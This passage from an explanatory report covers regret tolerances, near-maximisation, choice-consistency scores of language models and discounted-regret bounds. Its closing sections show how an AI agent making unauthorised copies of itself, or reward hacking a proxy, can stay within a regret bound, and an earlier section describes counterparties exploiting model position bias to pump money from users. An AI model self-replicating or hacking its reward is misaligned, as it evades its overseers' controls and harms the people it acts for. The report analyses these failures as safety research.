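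### How a near-maximiser chooses

The indices measure how far a record is from exact maximisation. Dziewulski asks instead which records could come from an agent that takes any option not significantly worse than the best. With u for utility, such an agent may choose x from a menu if

u(x) + δ(y) ≥ u(y) for every option y on the menu

where δ(y) is a tolerance that can differ from option to option. If the tolerance is the same for all options, the agent's choices are ε-optimal with ε equal to δ.

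Suppose a driver cares only about time, ignores differences of up to a minute, and has three roads that take 22, 22.6 and 23.2 minutes. If only the first two are open, the driver may take either, and the same is true of the last two. If we read this as indifference, the driver is indifferent within each pair. But the driver always takes the first road over the third, which is 1.2 minutes slower, so indifference is not transitive. Strict preference is still transitive, because if road A is more than a minute faster than B, and B is more than a minute faster than C, then A is more than two minutes faster than C.

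Dziewulski proves that this pattern characterises near-maximisers. We can't conclude that x is better than z just because the agent took x when z was available, since z might be slightly better. But suppose z is objectively better than some option y, by enough that the agent would never take y with z on offer. Then

u(x) ≥ u(z) − δ(z) > u(y)

so the agent really does prefer x to y. The theorem says that, under mild conditions, a record fits a near-maximiser exactly when these strict preferences never go round in a circle. The judge can therefore recover part of the agent's true ranking even though the agent often fails to choose the best option.

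Afriat's index is a special case. Suppose the shopper reliably picks the larger of two baskets with the same proportions only if it is larger by some minimum percentage. On the first day, $11 would have bought the rejected basket enlarged by 10 per cent, to 3.3 kilos of apples and 4.4 of pears. If the shopper notices differences of 10 per cent, their purchase shows that they really prefer the first basket, and the next day's purchase shows the opposite. If they notice only larger differences, neither purchase shows a real preference and the contradiction disappears. Dziewulski proves that the index is always the reciprocal of the threshold at which this happens, expressed as a ratio, which here gives 1/1.1, or 0.909. For the shopper with the two nearly identical baskets, the threshold is a difference of about 0.2 per cent, which few people would notice.

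The judge can't tell from such a record why the agent fell short. Dziewulski shows that in the standard consumer setting, an agent that misses small differences leaves the same kinds of record as one that stops looking once an option is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Passing the test also doesn't show that the loss is small, because the theorem puts no limit on δ. To get a limit, the judge has to assume one, for example by specifying how much larger a basket must be before the agent is sure to notice the difference.

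### Nearly obeying the axioms of expected utility

When an agent chooses between gambles, the judge may want to know whether it is close to maximising *expected* utility. The main condition for this is the independence axiom. If an agent prefers one gamble to another, it should still prefer the first after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third.

Many people break this axiom. They prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair with a three-in-four chance of getting nothing mixed in, so the axiom requires the same preference in both. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, point out that the violation is small. In a standard psychological model of such choices, raising the 25 per cent chance to 27 per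 cent is enough to restore the preference for the $3,000 gamble.

They prove that an agent whose violations are all small has a standard utility function close to the one that describes its behaviour. A gamble's score is the chance of getting the best prize, rather than the worst, that the agent finds as good as the gamble. An expected-utility maximiser's score for a fifty-fifty mixture of two gambles is the average of their scores. The size of a violation is the difference between the mixture's score and that average. If the gambles score 0.6 and 0.4 but the mixture scores 0.51, the violation is 0.01.

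Suppose that every violation, for any gambles mixed in any proportion, is smaller than η, and that there are n possible prizes. Then some utility function describes the agent's choices exactly, and some expected utility function differs from it by less than (n − 1)η for every gamble. Both functions run from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best. With three prizes and an η of 0.01, the two functions differ by less than 0.02. By the 2δ bound, the agent's regret, judged by the expected utility function, is then at most 0.04.

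The guarantee weakens to n²η if the judge measures violations of the independence axiom itself by how far the mixing proportions would have to change. With the same η, this is 0.09 for three prizes. For ten prizes it is 1, the whole length of the scale, so it guarantees nothing.

The theorems require that the agent can compare any two gambles and that its preferences are continuous and exactly transitive. Dziewulski's near-maximiser fails this last condition because its apparent indifference is not transitive. The theorems therefore may not apply even to an agent that loses very little utility. The version with (n − 1)η also requires that the best and worst gambles are prizes received with certainty and that a higher chance of the best prize is always better.

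When the agent doesn't know the probabilities, the result depends on how the violations grow with the stakes. If no violation exceeds η dollars, however high the stakes, then some assignment of probabilities gives every bet an expected payoff within 2η dollars of the agent's value for it. But an agent might think the chance of rain is between 40 and 60 per cent and value each bet by its worst expected payoff in that range. A bet that pays $10 if it rains is worth $4 to this agent, and so is a bet that pays $10 if it stays dry. Half of each bet pays $5 for certain, so the agent values the mixture at $5, $1 more than the average of the two. If the stakes are a hundred times higher, the difference is $100. The violations grow without limit, so the theorem doesn't apply to this agent.

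Chambers and Echenique prove similar results for choices over time. For example, if delay distorts the agent's comparisons by a factor of at most 1.05, its discounting stays within about 5 per cent of the standard exponential form.

### How well the indices agree

The shopper's two pairs of baskets suggest that a count and a cost could rank people very differently. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared four indices on the same 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. In an experiment, each customer made 22 decisions about how to divide tokens between two accounts, one of which would be chosen at random to pay out. The researchers also had records of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases over two years.

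| Rank correlation of Afriat's index with | Experiment | Supermarket purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Houtman–Maks index (a count) | 0.756 | 0.698 |
| Money pump index (a cost) | 0.944 | 0.890 |
| Minimum cost index (a cost) | 0.988 | 0.905 |

The minimum cost index is the lowest cost of removing every contradiction, as a share of total spending. The average correlation over all pairs of indices in both settings was 0.809. The three cost measures correlated more strongly with one another (0.79 to 0.99) than with the count of contradictions (0.58 to 0.79). So people with many contradictions usually also have costly ones, but their ranking still depends on whether the judge measures number or cost.

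*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) compares Afriat's index with a measure of how far a person's choices would have to move along the budget line to become consistent. The second measure is like judging the engineer by how far the dam is from its best height instead of by the money wasted. The two measures led to broadly the same conclusions.

Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between customers' consistency in the experiment and in the supermarket, whichever index they used. Even within a second experiment, the correlations between scores for decisions about risk, sharing and food were only 0.25 to 0.41. A judge who has measured an agent's consistency on one kind of decision should therefore test it again before assuming the agent is equally consistent on another.

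The average Afriat score was almost the same in both settings, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but it was stronger evidence of consistent choice in the experiment. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's choices among the budgets that person had faced and recalculated the score 10,000 times. In the experiment, 77 per cent of people scored higher than at least 95 per cent of their own shuffled records, compared with only 23 per cent in the supermarket. Some sets of prices leave an agent little chance to contradict itself, so a judge has to compare the score with what random choices would get at the same prices.

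Adding more goods makes this problem worse. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of purchases, a consumer who divides each budget at random among enough goods almost always passes. With many goods, a random basket costs about what average prices would imply, and Afriat's conditions have enough slack to absorb the small differences that remain.

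### Afriat scores of language models

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, measured the Afriat index of four models that were in wide use at the time. In each run, a model made 25 decisions about dividing 100 points, either between two accounts with different exchange rates, as a test of attitudes to risk, or between itself and another player. In the standard version the model got one question at a time, could see its earlier answers, and could name any division. The researchers also tried putting all 25 questions in one prompt, and offering 21 fixed divisions to choose from. They ran each version 100 times and reported these average scores:

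| Model and task | Standard version | All questions in one prompt | Fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, sharing | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, sharing | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), sharing | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
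| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), sharing | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

People's average scores in comparable experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for sharing. The two larger models scored above these ranges in every version. The two small models did about as well as people in the standard version but scored lower in the others, with Qwen falling to 0.739 on the risk task. Unlike a flip rate, this score reflects the size of the contradictions. For any admissible utility function, a model with an index of 0.739 could have saved about a quarter of its budget on at least one decision.

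Wang and colleagues also told the models to answer as people of various ages, sexes and occupations. This had no significant effect on the models' Afriat scores, but in a separate set of games it significantly changed their choices in 36 per cent of comparisons. An agent can switch to a different utility function and be just as consistent, so a judge who looks only at the Afriat score will miss the change.

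The evidence on roles is mixed. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning a model a role such as economist or biotechnology expert made it violate GARP considerably more often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the kind of decision. It recommends using them to diagnose a particular system, not as evidence that language models have stable utility functions.

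High scores may also reflect easy tests. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on decisions about risk, time, sharing and food, but notes that the tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets. He suggests richer tests, since a model can answer thousands of questions cheaply. Random choices pass easily when there are many goods, so a tester who adds goods will also have to add budgets.

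Models did much worse on a harder test of moral questions. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) asked 39 models how much they agreed with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. More agreement isn't necessarily better, so he assumed that each model has an ideal set of answers and prefers answers closer to it. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose from 100 randomly drawn sets of answers, where agreeing more with one statement meant agreeing less with others.

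Seven of the 39 models chose more consistently than 95 per cent of simulations that chose at random. About two would be expected to do so by chance. The other 32 may be less erratic than this suggests, because a model could be forced to contradict itself if its preferred answers were not among the 100 options. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which newer systems have since replaced.

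GARP also assumes that an agent has one fixed ranking, but many language models choose partly at random. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) therefore tests two newer models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, against the random utility model, which allows the ranking to vary between answers.

Andrews proposes training models to be consistent, with a penalty of one minus Afriat's index on made-up shopping or investment problems, so nobody would have to label the right answers. But he warns that a model can satisfy every axiom while its beliefs and aims are both terrible. Buchanan and Foster found broadly stable investment preferences in the models they tested, but point out that these may not be right for the task a user delegates. A model that puts a cautious pensioner's savings into risky shares can have a perfect Afriat score.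 When an agent acts for someone else, the judge should therefore find out what that person wants and measure regret by that person's utility function instead of inferring one from the agent's choices.

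## Setting the tolerance for an agent that acts many times

After settling on a utility function, the judge chooses ε, the largest regret that still counts as nearly optimal. A tolerance of one minute is easy to interpret for a single choice, but a driver who loses a minute on every trip loses more than eight hours in 500 trips. A judge who sets a tolerance for each choice therefore also needs to know the total loss it allows.

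### From the loss per step to the total

Suppose an agent acts at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, and receives some utility r at each step. Researchers usually multiply the utility at step t by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 (a different γ from the one in the Max-Cut problem), so later utility counts for less. With γ = 0.99, utility received at step 100 counts for 37 per cent as much as the same utility at step 0.

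V*(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The *per-step loss* is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which includes the action's later consequences. If a driver skips a fuel stop today and runs out of fuel tomorrow, the time lost tomorrow is part of today's loss.

By these definitions, averaging over chance,

V*(s₀) = loss₀ + r₀ + γV*(s₁)

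The same equation holds for s₁, so we can substitute it for the last term:

V*(s₀) = (loss₀ + γ·loss₁) + (r₀ + γ·r₁) + γ²V*(s₂)

If we keep substituting, the last term shrinks to nothing as long as utilities are bounded. The r terms add up to the value of the agent's own policy, so the rest is its regret:

total regret = average of (loss₀ + γ·loss₁ + γ²·loss₂ + …)

If no step loses more than ε, the total discounted loss is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.01 per step can total 1.

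Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version that compares any two policies. They also show why the judge has to assume optimal behaviour after each step. Suppose a driver could take one minute to collect a toll tag for an express lane that takes 15 minutes instead of 22. She never collects it, and if she had one she would still queue in the ordinary lane. If the judge assumes that she will keep her habits, collecting the tag would waste a minute, so she seems to lose nothing by declining it. If the judge assumes that she would use the tag well, she loses about seven minutes each morning without it. She could save that time only by choosing the express lane when she has a tag, which is a state she never enters.

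The total also depends on how often the agent decides. An agent that loses 0.01 per decision loses 0.6 in an hour if it decides once a minute and 36 if it decides once a second. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (Blanchet, Hao and Xu, 2026) studies agents that control systems such as service queues over a fixed period, where the interval between decisions can be as short as the designer likes. The agent holds each action for only one interval, so the difference in value between two actions shrinks in proportion to the interval. An agent that decides more often therefore faces more near-ties, and errors of the same size will change more of its choices. To compare fast and slow agents, a judge should set the tolerance per hour, not per decision.

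The total can grow much more slowly if the agent learns. Under Blanchet and colleagues' assumptions, the error after k practice runs shrinks as 1/√k, and the loss, which is proportional to the square of the error, shrinks as 1/k. If the loss is 1 on the first run and 1/k on the kth, the total over a thousand runs is about 7.5.

### When the agent's estimates are wrong

An agent that misjudges the value of each action by at most δ loses at most 2δ on a single choice. If it does so at every step, its total regret is at most

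2δ/(1 − γ)

*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) proved this bound for every starting state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it is 2. An agent can lose this much if it makes the same error at every step, for example if it always overrates one road by δ and underrates by δ another road that is 2δ better.

Some agents estimate the values of states instead of actions and know the immediate payoffs exactly. Their errors affect only what comes after the next step, so the bound is multiplied by γ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calculates that with γ = 0.99 the regret is at most 198 times the error, and calls this bound pessimistic but finite. An agent may also settle for an action that looks slightly worse than the best. The course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* show that a shortfall of at most ε at each step adds at most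 ε/(1 − γ) to the regret.

A judge who doesn't know the true values can't know δ, but Singh and Yee describe a way to bound it. The judge recalculates the value of each state once, using the agent's estimates for the states that can follow, and notes the largest change, c. Then δ is at most c/(1 − γ). But if γ is 0.99 and c is 0.01, this guarantees only that δ is at most 1 and the regret at most 200. That guarantee is useless if each step's reward is between 0 and 1, because no policy can then lose more than 100.

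### A trader who steers the flips

Flips between nearly equal options matter most when somebody else can cause them and profit from them. Suppose an agent owns item A and finds A, B and C equally good. It would not normally pay to swap one for another, but the wording of an offer can make it overrate the offered item by slightly more than 0.01. A trader who words offers this way can charge the agent 0.01 each time to swap A for B, B for C and C for A. The agent then owns A again and has lost 0.03, and the trader can start over. After 1,000 swaps the agent has lost 10.

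Each of these choices has a regret of 0.01, so a judge who checks them one at a time with that tolerance will pass them all. Discounting can also understate the loss. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is just under 1, although the agent is 10 poorer.

Philosophers call this arrangement a money pump. They usually discuss agents whose preferences form a cycle without any disturbance. The book *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so prefers one to two and two to three for the sake of health. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. A trader can offer to swap the drinker's one-lump cup for a three-lump cup, then that cup for a two-lump cup, and then, for a small charge, the two-lump cup for the original. The drinker accepts each swap and ends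 up paying for the cup they started with.

A drinker who knows all the offers in advance can avoid this. They can foresee that they would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave them with the original cup and less money. They therefore stop after the first trade, with three lumps. But a trader can turn this foresight against them by reversing the order of the offers:

1. The drinker can pay a cent to keep the one-lump cup and end the trading.
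2. If they refuse, they can swap it for two lumps, which also ends the trading.
3. If they refuse again, they can swap it for three lumps or keep it for nothing.

At the third offer the drinker would take three lumps. Knowing this, they would take two lumps at the second offer, since they prefer two to three. The first offer is therefore a choice between two lumps and paying a cent for one lump, so they pay the cent, although they could have had the same cup for free by refusing every offer. If each preference in the cycle is strong enough to outweigh a cent, a longer series of offers can cost the drinker more than $1,000,000.

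The book is meant to show that such preferences are irrational, so it excludes cases where the trader knows more than the agent, since an agent can lose to a better-informed opponent without being irrational. When we judge an agent by regret, we still count such a loss, because the agent has lost the 10 whether or not the trader knew more.

A very small tolerance offers some protection. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* points out that a trader must charge less than the agent's margin of preference, and a payment that small may not exist. If an agent will give up at most 0.3 cents for a swap, the trader can't charge it a cent, but could charge it a cent with a probability of one in four, which costs the agent 0.25 cents on average. The post answers that arbitrarily small probabilities may not exist either, but that would only protect an agent with an extremely small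 margin.

Buchanan and Foster warn that a counterparty could use a cycle in a language model's choices to take money from the person it acts for. The twelve models they tested ranked investments almost perfectly consistently. But when a model was nearly indifferent between options, its bias towards one position in the list could change its choice, and so could adding a plainly inferior third option. A counterparty could exploit these changes. Even a model that ranked everything consistently under any fixed layout could go round a cycle if the counterparty chose a new layout for each offer.

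### When random flips add up more slowly

Noise makes Driver P flip at random on 30 per cent of trips. Each flip loses 0.01 minutes, so P loses 3 minutes in 1,000 trips. Someone who could make P flip on every trip would raise this loss to 10 minutes.

Losses from random flips don't accumulate if the agent can undo the flips for free. Suppose the three items are worth 10.00, 9.99 and 9.98, swaps cost nothing, and only the item the agent holds at the end counts. Even if noise makes the agent swap a thousand times, the agent will lose at most 0.02. A swap before the last step has a per-step loss of zero, because an agent acting optimally afterwards would swap back. The trader's cycle is costly because the agent can't recover its payments.

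Random errors can still be ruinous if they are not confined to near-ties. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that acts at random with probability p at each step and otherwise follows the optimal policy. If each step pays between 0 and R, they show that its loss is at most

R × p / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − p)))

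With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, this is about 50, half the most any policy can earn. A climber who earns 1 for each safe step, but falls at the first slip and earns nothing more, would lose exactly this much by slipping one time in a hundred.

Even without a trader, errors can all be in the same direction. If filing a form would save someone five cents a day, putting it off until tomorrow costs only five cents, but putting it off every day for a year costs $18.25. *Procrastination and Obedience* (Akerlof, 1991) models repeated decisions like this, in which each error is small but the total loss can be large. Philosophers treat them as *dynamic choice problems*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes as series of choices that each seem to suit a person's concerns but together serve them badly.

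### The scale of the tolerance

Multiplying a utility function by 100 leaves the agent's preferences the same, as Cox and colleagues pointed out in the auction dispute, so an ε of 1 means nothing until we fix a scale. If we express ε as a share of the range from the worst outcome to the best, adding one very bad outcome can greatly loosen the tolerance. If utilities run from 0 to 100, a tolerance of 1 per cent is 1. Adding a single outcome with a utility of −9,900 raises the range to 10,000 and the tolerance to 100, which admits every outcome from 0 to 100.

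The new outcome does not have to be one the agent is likely to bring about. A designer might include it with a huge penalty so that the agent will avoid it, and this would loosen the tolerance for everything else.

A judge could instead set the tolerance as a fixed amount in a named unit, such as minutes, or as a share of what the agent could gain over a named baseline. This table compares the three kinds of tolerance for an agent whose best policy is worth 100 and whose baseline policy is worth 60. In the last column, the original utilities are multiplied by 10, so a tolerance that keeps its meaning should also be ten times as large.

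| Tolerance | Utilities from 0 to 100 | Outcome at −9,900 added | Original utilities multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% of the range | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 1% of the gain over the baseline | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 |

The fixed amount works well if the unit means something, but it has to change whenever the unit does. The share of the gain still works after both changes, provided that the baseline policy carries no risk of the added outcome. However, the judge can make it as lenient as they like by choosing a poor baseline. If the baseline is the coast road, the driver's best route saves 13 minutes, and a tolerance of 5 per cent of that gain is 0.65 minutes, which admits the tunnel but not the coast road. If the baseline is a bicycle ride of 300 minutes, 5 per cent of the gain is 13.9 minutes and the coast road passes too. If the baseline is already as good as the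 best policy, there is no gain to take a share of.

Discounting also changes the scale. Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in discounted utility does not necessarily mean that the agent nearly succeeded. Suppose an agent's only task is to reach a goal worth 1, which takes 100 steps, and γ is 0.95. At the start, the goal's discounted value is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so an agent that never reaches it is still within a fixed tolerance of 0.01. Yet that agent has lost 100 per cent of the possible gain over standing still.

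Values can be on different scales even when γ is the same. Kakade and Langford multiply every value by 1 − γ, which keeps a policy's value within the range of a single step's payoff, while *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses ordinary discounted sums. With γ = 0.99, a regret of 0.01 on the first scale equals a regret of 1 on the second.

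### In every state, or on average from the start

A policy can be ε-optimal in every state, so that its regret is at most ε wherever the agent begins, or only on average from the agent's usual starting point. *Global Optimization for Value Function Approximation* (2010) calls the worst-case regret the *robust policy loss* and the average regret from the usual starting point the *expected policy loss*.

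Suppose that on one morning in 1,000, both the bridge and the tunnel are closed. The driver can take the coast road and arrive in 35 minutes, or wait for the bridge to reopen and arrive in 240. Waiting has a regret of 205 minutes, which is 0.205 minutes when averaged over all mornings. If ε is half a minute on average and the driver is optimal on every other morning, waiting is within the tolerance. That tolerance allows a regret of up to 500 minutes on the morning of the closures, more than either option has, so it doesn't constrain the driver's choice. If ε is instead half a minute in every state, the driver has to take the coast road.

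An average tolerance of ε can leave the agent's behaviour in a state unconstrained if the probability of reaching that state, multiplied by the largest possible loss there, is at most ε. (If the agent may return to the state, we replace the probability with the expected discounted number of visits.) Setting a tolerance for every state constrains the agent in these states too, which matters if it could do harm in rare states. But the judge then has to know what the agent would do in every state, including states it will never enter. Singh and Yee can guarantee a bound for every state only because they assume that the agent's errors are at most δ in all of them.

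Kakade and Langford suggest a compromise for training, which is to start the agent in unusual states more often than they occur. This also works for testing. If one test in ten begins with both crossings closed, a driver who waits has an average regret of 20.5 minutes and fails. Regret is never negative, so a driver who passes this test with an ε of half a minute can lose at most 0.5/0.1 = 5 minutes when both crossings are closed.

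### The order in which to decide

The judge should settle all this before seeing how the agent performs, because it is easy to find a baseline or a discount factor that lets a favoured agent pass. The judge first fixes the utility function, its unit and the available options, because the size of a loss depends on them. The judge then sets the period, the discount factor and the number of decisions the agent will make, followed by the states in which its regret has to be small. The judge needs all of these to choose a total tolerance, either as a fixed amount or as a share of the gain over a baseline. The per-step tolerance is the total divided by the number of steps, or multiplied by 1 − γ if there is discounting. Finally, the judge has to decide whether the perturbations will be random or come from somebody who stands to gain, because this determines how often the test should make the agent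 flip.

Suppose an employer accepts a total loss of 50 minutes over a year of 250 trips, or 0.2 minutes a trip. The loss is measured without discounting and averaged over the mornings as they normally occur. Under random perturbations, driver P loses 0.75 minutes over the year and passes, while driver Q loses 125 and fails. If the owner of a rival toll road could plant a false report every morning and make P flip each time, P would lose 2.5 minutes and still pass. A single false report that made Q flip would use up the year's tolerance.

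## How unsafe behaviour fits inside the tolerance

An employer who allows a driver 50 lost minutes a year limits only the time lost. Driver P passes even if he speeds past a school every morning, because speeding doesn't make the trip longer. Any bound on regret has this gap, because it limits only the utility lost. An agent within the bound may do anything that hardly changes that amount.

In this report, behaviour is *unsafe* if it breaks a standard stated separately from the utility function, such as a rule against resisting shutdown. Unsafe behaviour can have small regret because the utility function omits the harm, the harm is rare or comes late, or a gain offsets it.

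### Four routes past a bound on regret

If a driver's utility function counts only minutes, crossing the bridge has the same value whether or not the driver throws rubbish out of the window. Littering therefore has zero regret and passes even when ε is zero. The severity of the harm makes no difference. If the driver threw out burning rags, the trip would still have a value of −22.

Suppose the utility function does count the harm, but the harm is rare. If each run of a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of 1,000, the expected loss per run is 0.000001 × 1,000 = 0.001, a hundredth of a tolerance of 0.1. A tester who watches 10,000 runs has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the harm. If people then run the policy ten million times a day, the harm will happen about ten times a day.

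Setting the tolerance in every state helps if the agent misbehaves only in a rare situation, like the morning when both crossings are closed. It doesn't help if the agent takes an everyday action with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, because that action has a regret of 0.001 wherever the agent takes it.

Some guarantees for learning agents explicitly exclude rare cases. A commenter on the forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, which concerns AI systems that learn what people value, suggests aiming for a bound under which, with high probability, the agent is ε-optimal by a certain time. If that probability is 99 per cent, the bound doesn't limit the loss in the other 1 per cent of cases.

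Discounting shrinks late harm just as averaging shrinks rare harm. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 100 after 1,000 steps counts as 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004. An agent that acts once a second takes less than 17 minutes to reach that loss. With γ = 0.999, the same loss would count as about 37, and the policy would fail.

A tolerance applied in every state can't catch late harm that the agent can't undo. When the agent sets the harm in motion, its regret is 0.004. After that, every available action leads to the loss, so the loss adds no regret to any of them. A judge concerned with safety has to worry about such cases even if, as another commenter under the same post thinks, most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences.

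A harmful act can fall within the tolerance even if the harm is immediate and certain and the utility function counts it in full. Slater (2023), in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, discusses an example by the philosopher Tim Mulgan. A trolley with ten people on board is heading for a cliff. The best option is to push a heavy sandbag into its path, which saves all ten. Another option is to shoot a bystander, Bob, so that his body falls onto the tracks and stops the trolley. This saves ten people and kills one, so it achieves about 90 per cent of the possible good.

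According to *satisficing consequentialism*, an act is right if its consequences are good enough. If 90 per cent is good enough, shooting Bob is permissible. Slater notes that this is more embarrassing than the killings ordinary consequentialists sometimes have to condone. Ordinary consequentialists can at least reply that the killing had the best consequences, but here the sandbag was the better option.

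The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell tried to repair the view by adding the condition that people who make more than the required effort must do as much good as that effort allows. Slater replies with a case in which shooting Bob is slightly easier than pushing the sandbag, though it still takes more effort than morality requires. If no better option takes as little effort, the shooting satisfies the new condition too.

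The next table shows how large a harm a policy can cause and still pass a tolerance of 0.1, if it is otherwise as good as the best policy.

| How the harm enters | Largest harm that passes |
|---|---|
| The utility function leaves it out | No limit |
| It has a one-in-a-million chance of happening | 100,000 |
| It comes after 1,000 steps, with γ = 0.99 | About 2,300 |
| It comes with an extra gain of 500 | 500.1 |

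### Finishing the task, with or without a copy

Suppose an AI agent can do nothing, finish its task, or finish the task and also make an unauthorised copy of itself. The utility function subtracts 0.05 for the computing time used to make the copy and doesn't count any other effect of the copy. A separate safety standard forbids unauthorised copies.

| Policy | Value | Regret | Passes with ε = 0.1 | Meets the safety standard |
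|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the task | 100 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Finish the task and make a copy | 99.95 | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | No | Yes |

Doing nothing is safe but has 2,000 times the regret of copying itself. If the tolerance of 0.1 applies to average regret over many runs, the agent stays within it even if it copies itself on every run, but exceeds it if it does nothing on more than one run in a thousand.

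A small perturbation can turn the safe, optimal policy into the copying one. The action gap is 0.05, so an agent that misjudges each value by slightly more than 0.025 may start copying itself. The error would have to reach 50 to make the agent do nothing. Switching to copying loses very little utility, but it makes the agent break the rule.

Choice stability would count this flip, but it counts harmless flips equally. Suppose the agent can also finish the task by reading its files in a different order, which also wastes 0.05. Three agents, R, S and T, make 1,000 runs each. R switches to the other order on 300 runs. S copies itself once. T overrates copying by 10, so it copies itself every time, and no error smaller than about 5 will change its choice.

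| Agent | Flips | Average regret | Unauthorised copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 300 | 0.015 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| T | 0 | 0.05 | 1,000 |

All three agents are within the tolerance. T is the most stable, but it is consistently unsafe. S does better than R by both criteria, even though S broke the rule and R never did.

Tightening the tolerance doesn't solve the problem. The 0.05 of utility lost when an agent copies itself reflects the computing time used, not how dangerous the copy might be. An average tolerance of 0.04 would exclude T but still admit an agent that copied itself on 80 per cent of its runs. To limit copying to one run in a million, the judge would have to set ε at 0.00000005, which would also exclude R, whose flips do no harm.

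### When the unsafe policy is the best one

In this example an exact maximiser would be safe, but only because making a copy wastes time. If the copy could share the work and finish the task sooner, copying might be worth 100.05 and finishing alone 100. An exact maximiser would then copy itself on every run, with zero regret.

The safe policy would now have a regret of 0.05. A tolerance of 0.1 would still admit it, but a tolerance of 0.01 would exclude it and keep the copying policy. So when the utility function is flawed, requiring the agent to maximise it more closely can make the agent less safe.

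The pursuit of optimality can also lead an agent into danger while it is still learning. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents that must eventually behave optimally in any environment. If such an agent gives up on something after a few poor results, it ignores the possibility that one more attempt would bring the highest possible reward from then on. Past experience can never rule this out, so an agent guaranteed to become optimal has to keep trying everything.

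The paper proves that, with probability 1, any given event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or stops being regularly accessible to the agent. The proof assumes, roughly, that the environment doesn't offer near-perfect rewards for ever. The agent's shortfall from optimal behaviour may shrink towards zero, but only because the agent keeps running experiments that might destroy it.

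### Reward hacking among near-optimal policies

AI developers can seldom write down a reward function that covers everything they want, so they train agents on a *proxy*, an imperfect substitute for the true reward. An agent is *reward hacking* when it does well by the proxy but badly by the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when this is possible. They call a proxy *hackable* if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

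Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a set of rooms with a higher proxy score is never worth less to the owner than a set with a lower one.

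Even an unhackable proxy can allow a large loss. The second proxy gives the same score to a robot that never cleans the kitchen and one that cleans the whole house. Both have zero regret by that proxy, but the owner of the first robot loses a third of the possible value. The proxy still counts as unhackable because the definition rules out only reversed rankings, not ties.

The proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen. Another always cleans the attic and kitchen, and cleans the bedroom 99 per cent of the time.

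| Policy | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Attic and bedroom, never the kitchen | 2 | 2 |
| Attic and kitchen, bedroom 99% of the time | 1.99 | 2.99 |

The proxy gives the higher score to the policy that is worth 0.99 less to the owner. Both policies have a regret of at most 0.01 under the proxy, so a judge can't avoid this reversal by considering only nearly optimal policies.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. For any ε above zero, they consider the set of all policies, including random ones, whose regret by the proxy is at most ε. If neither the proxy nor the true reward is constant on this set, and they don't rank its members identically, then the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Roughly, a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. Unless two sets of weights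 produce the same ranking, some change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other, and this change can be made small enough to fit inside any tolerance above zero.

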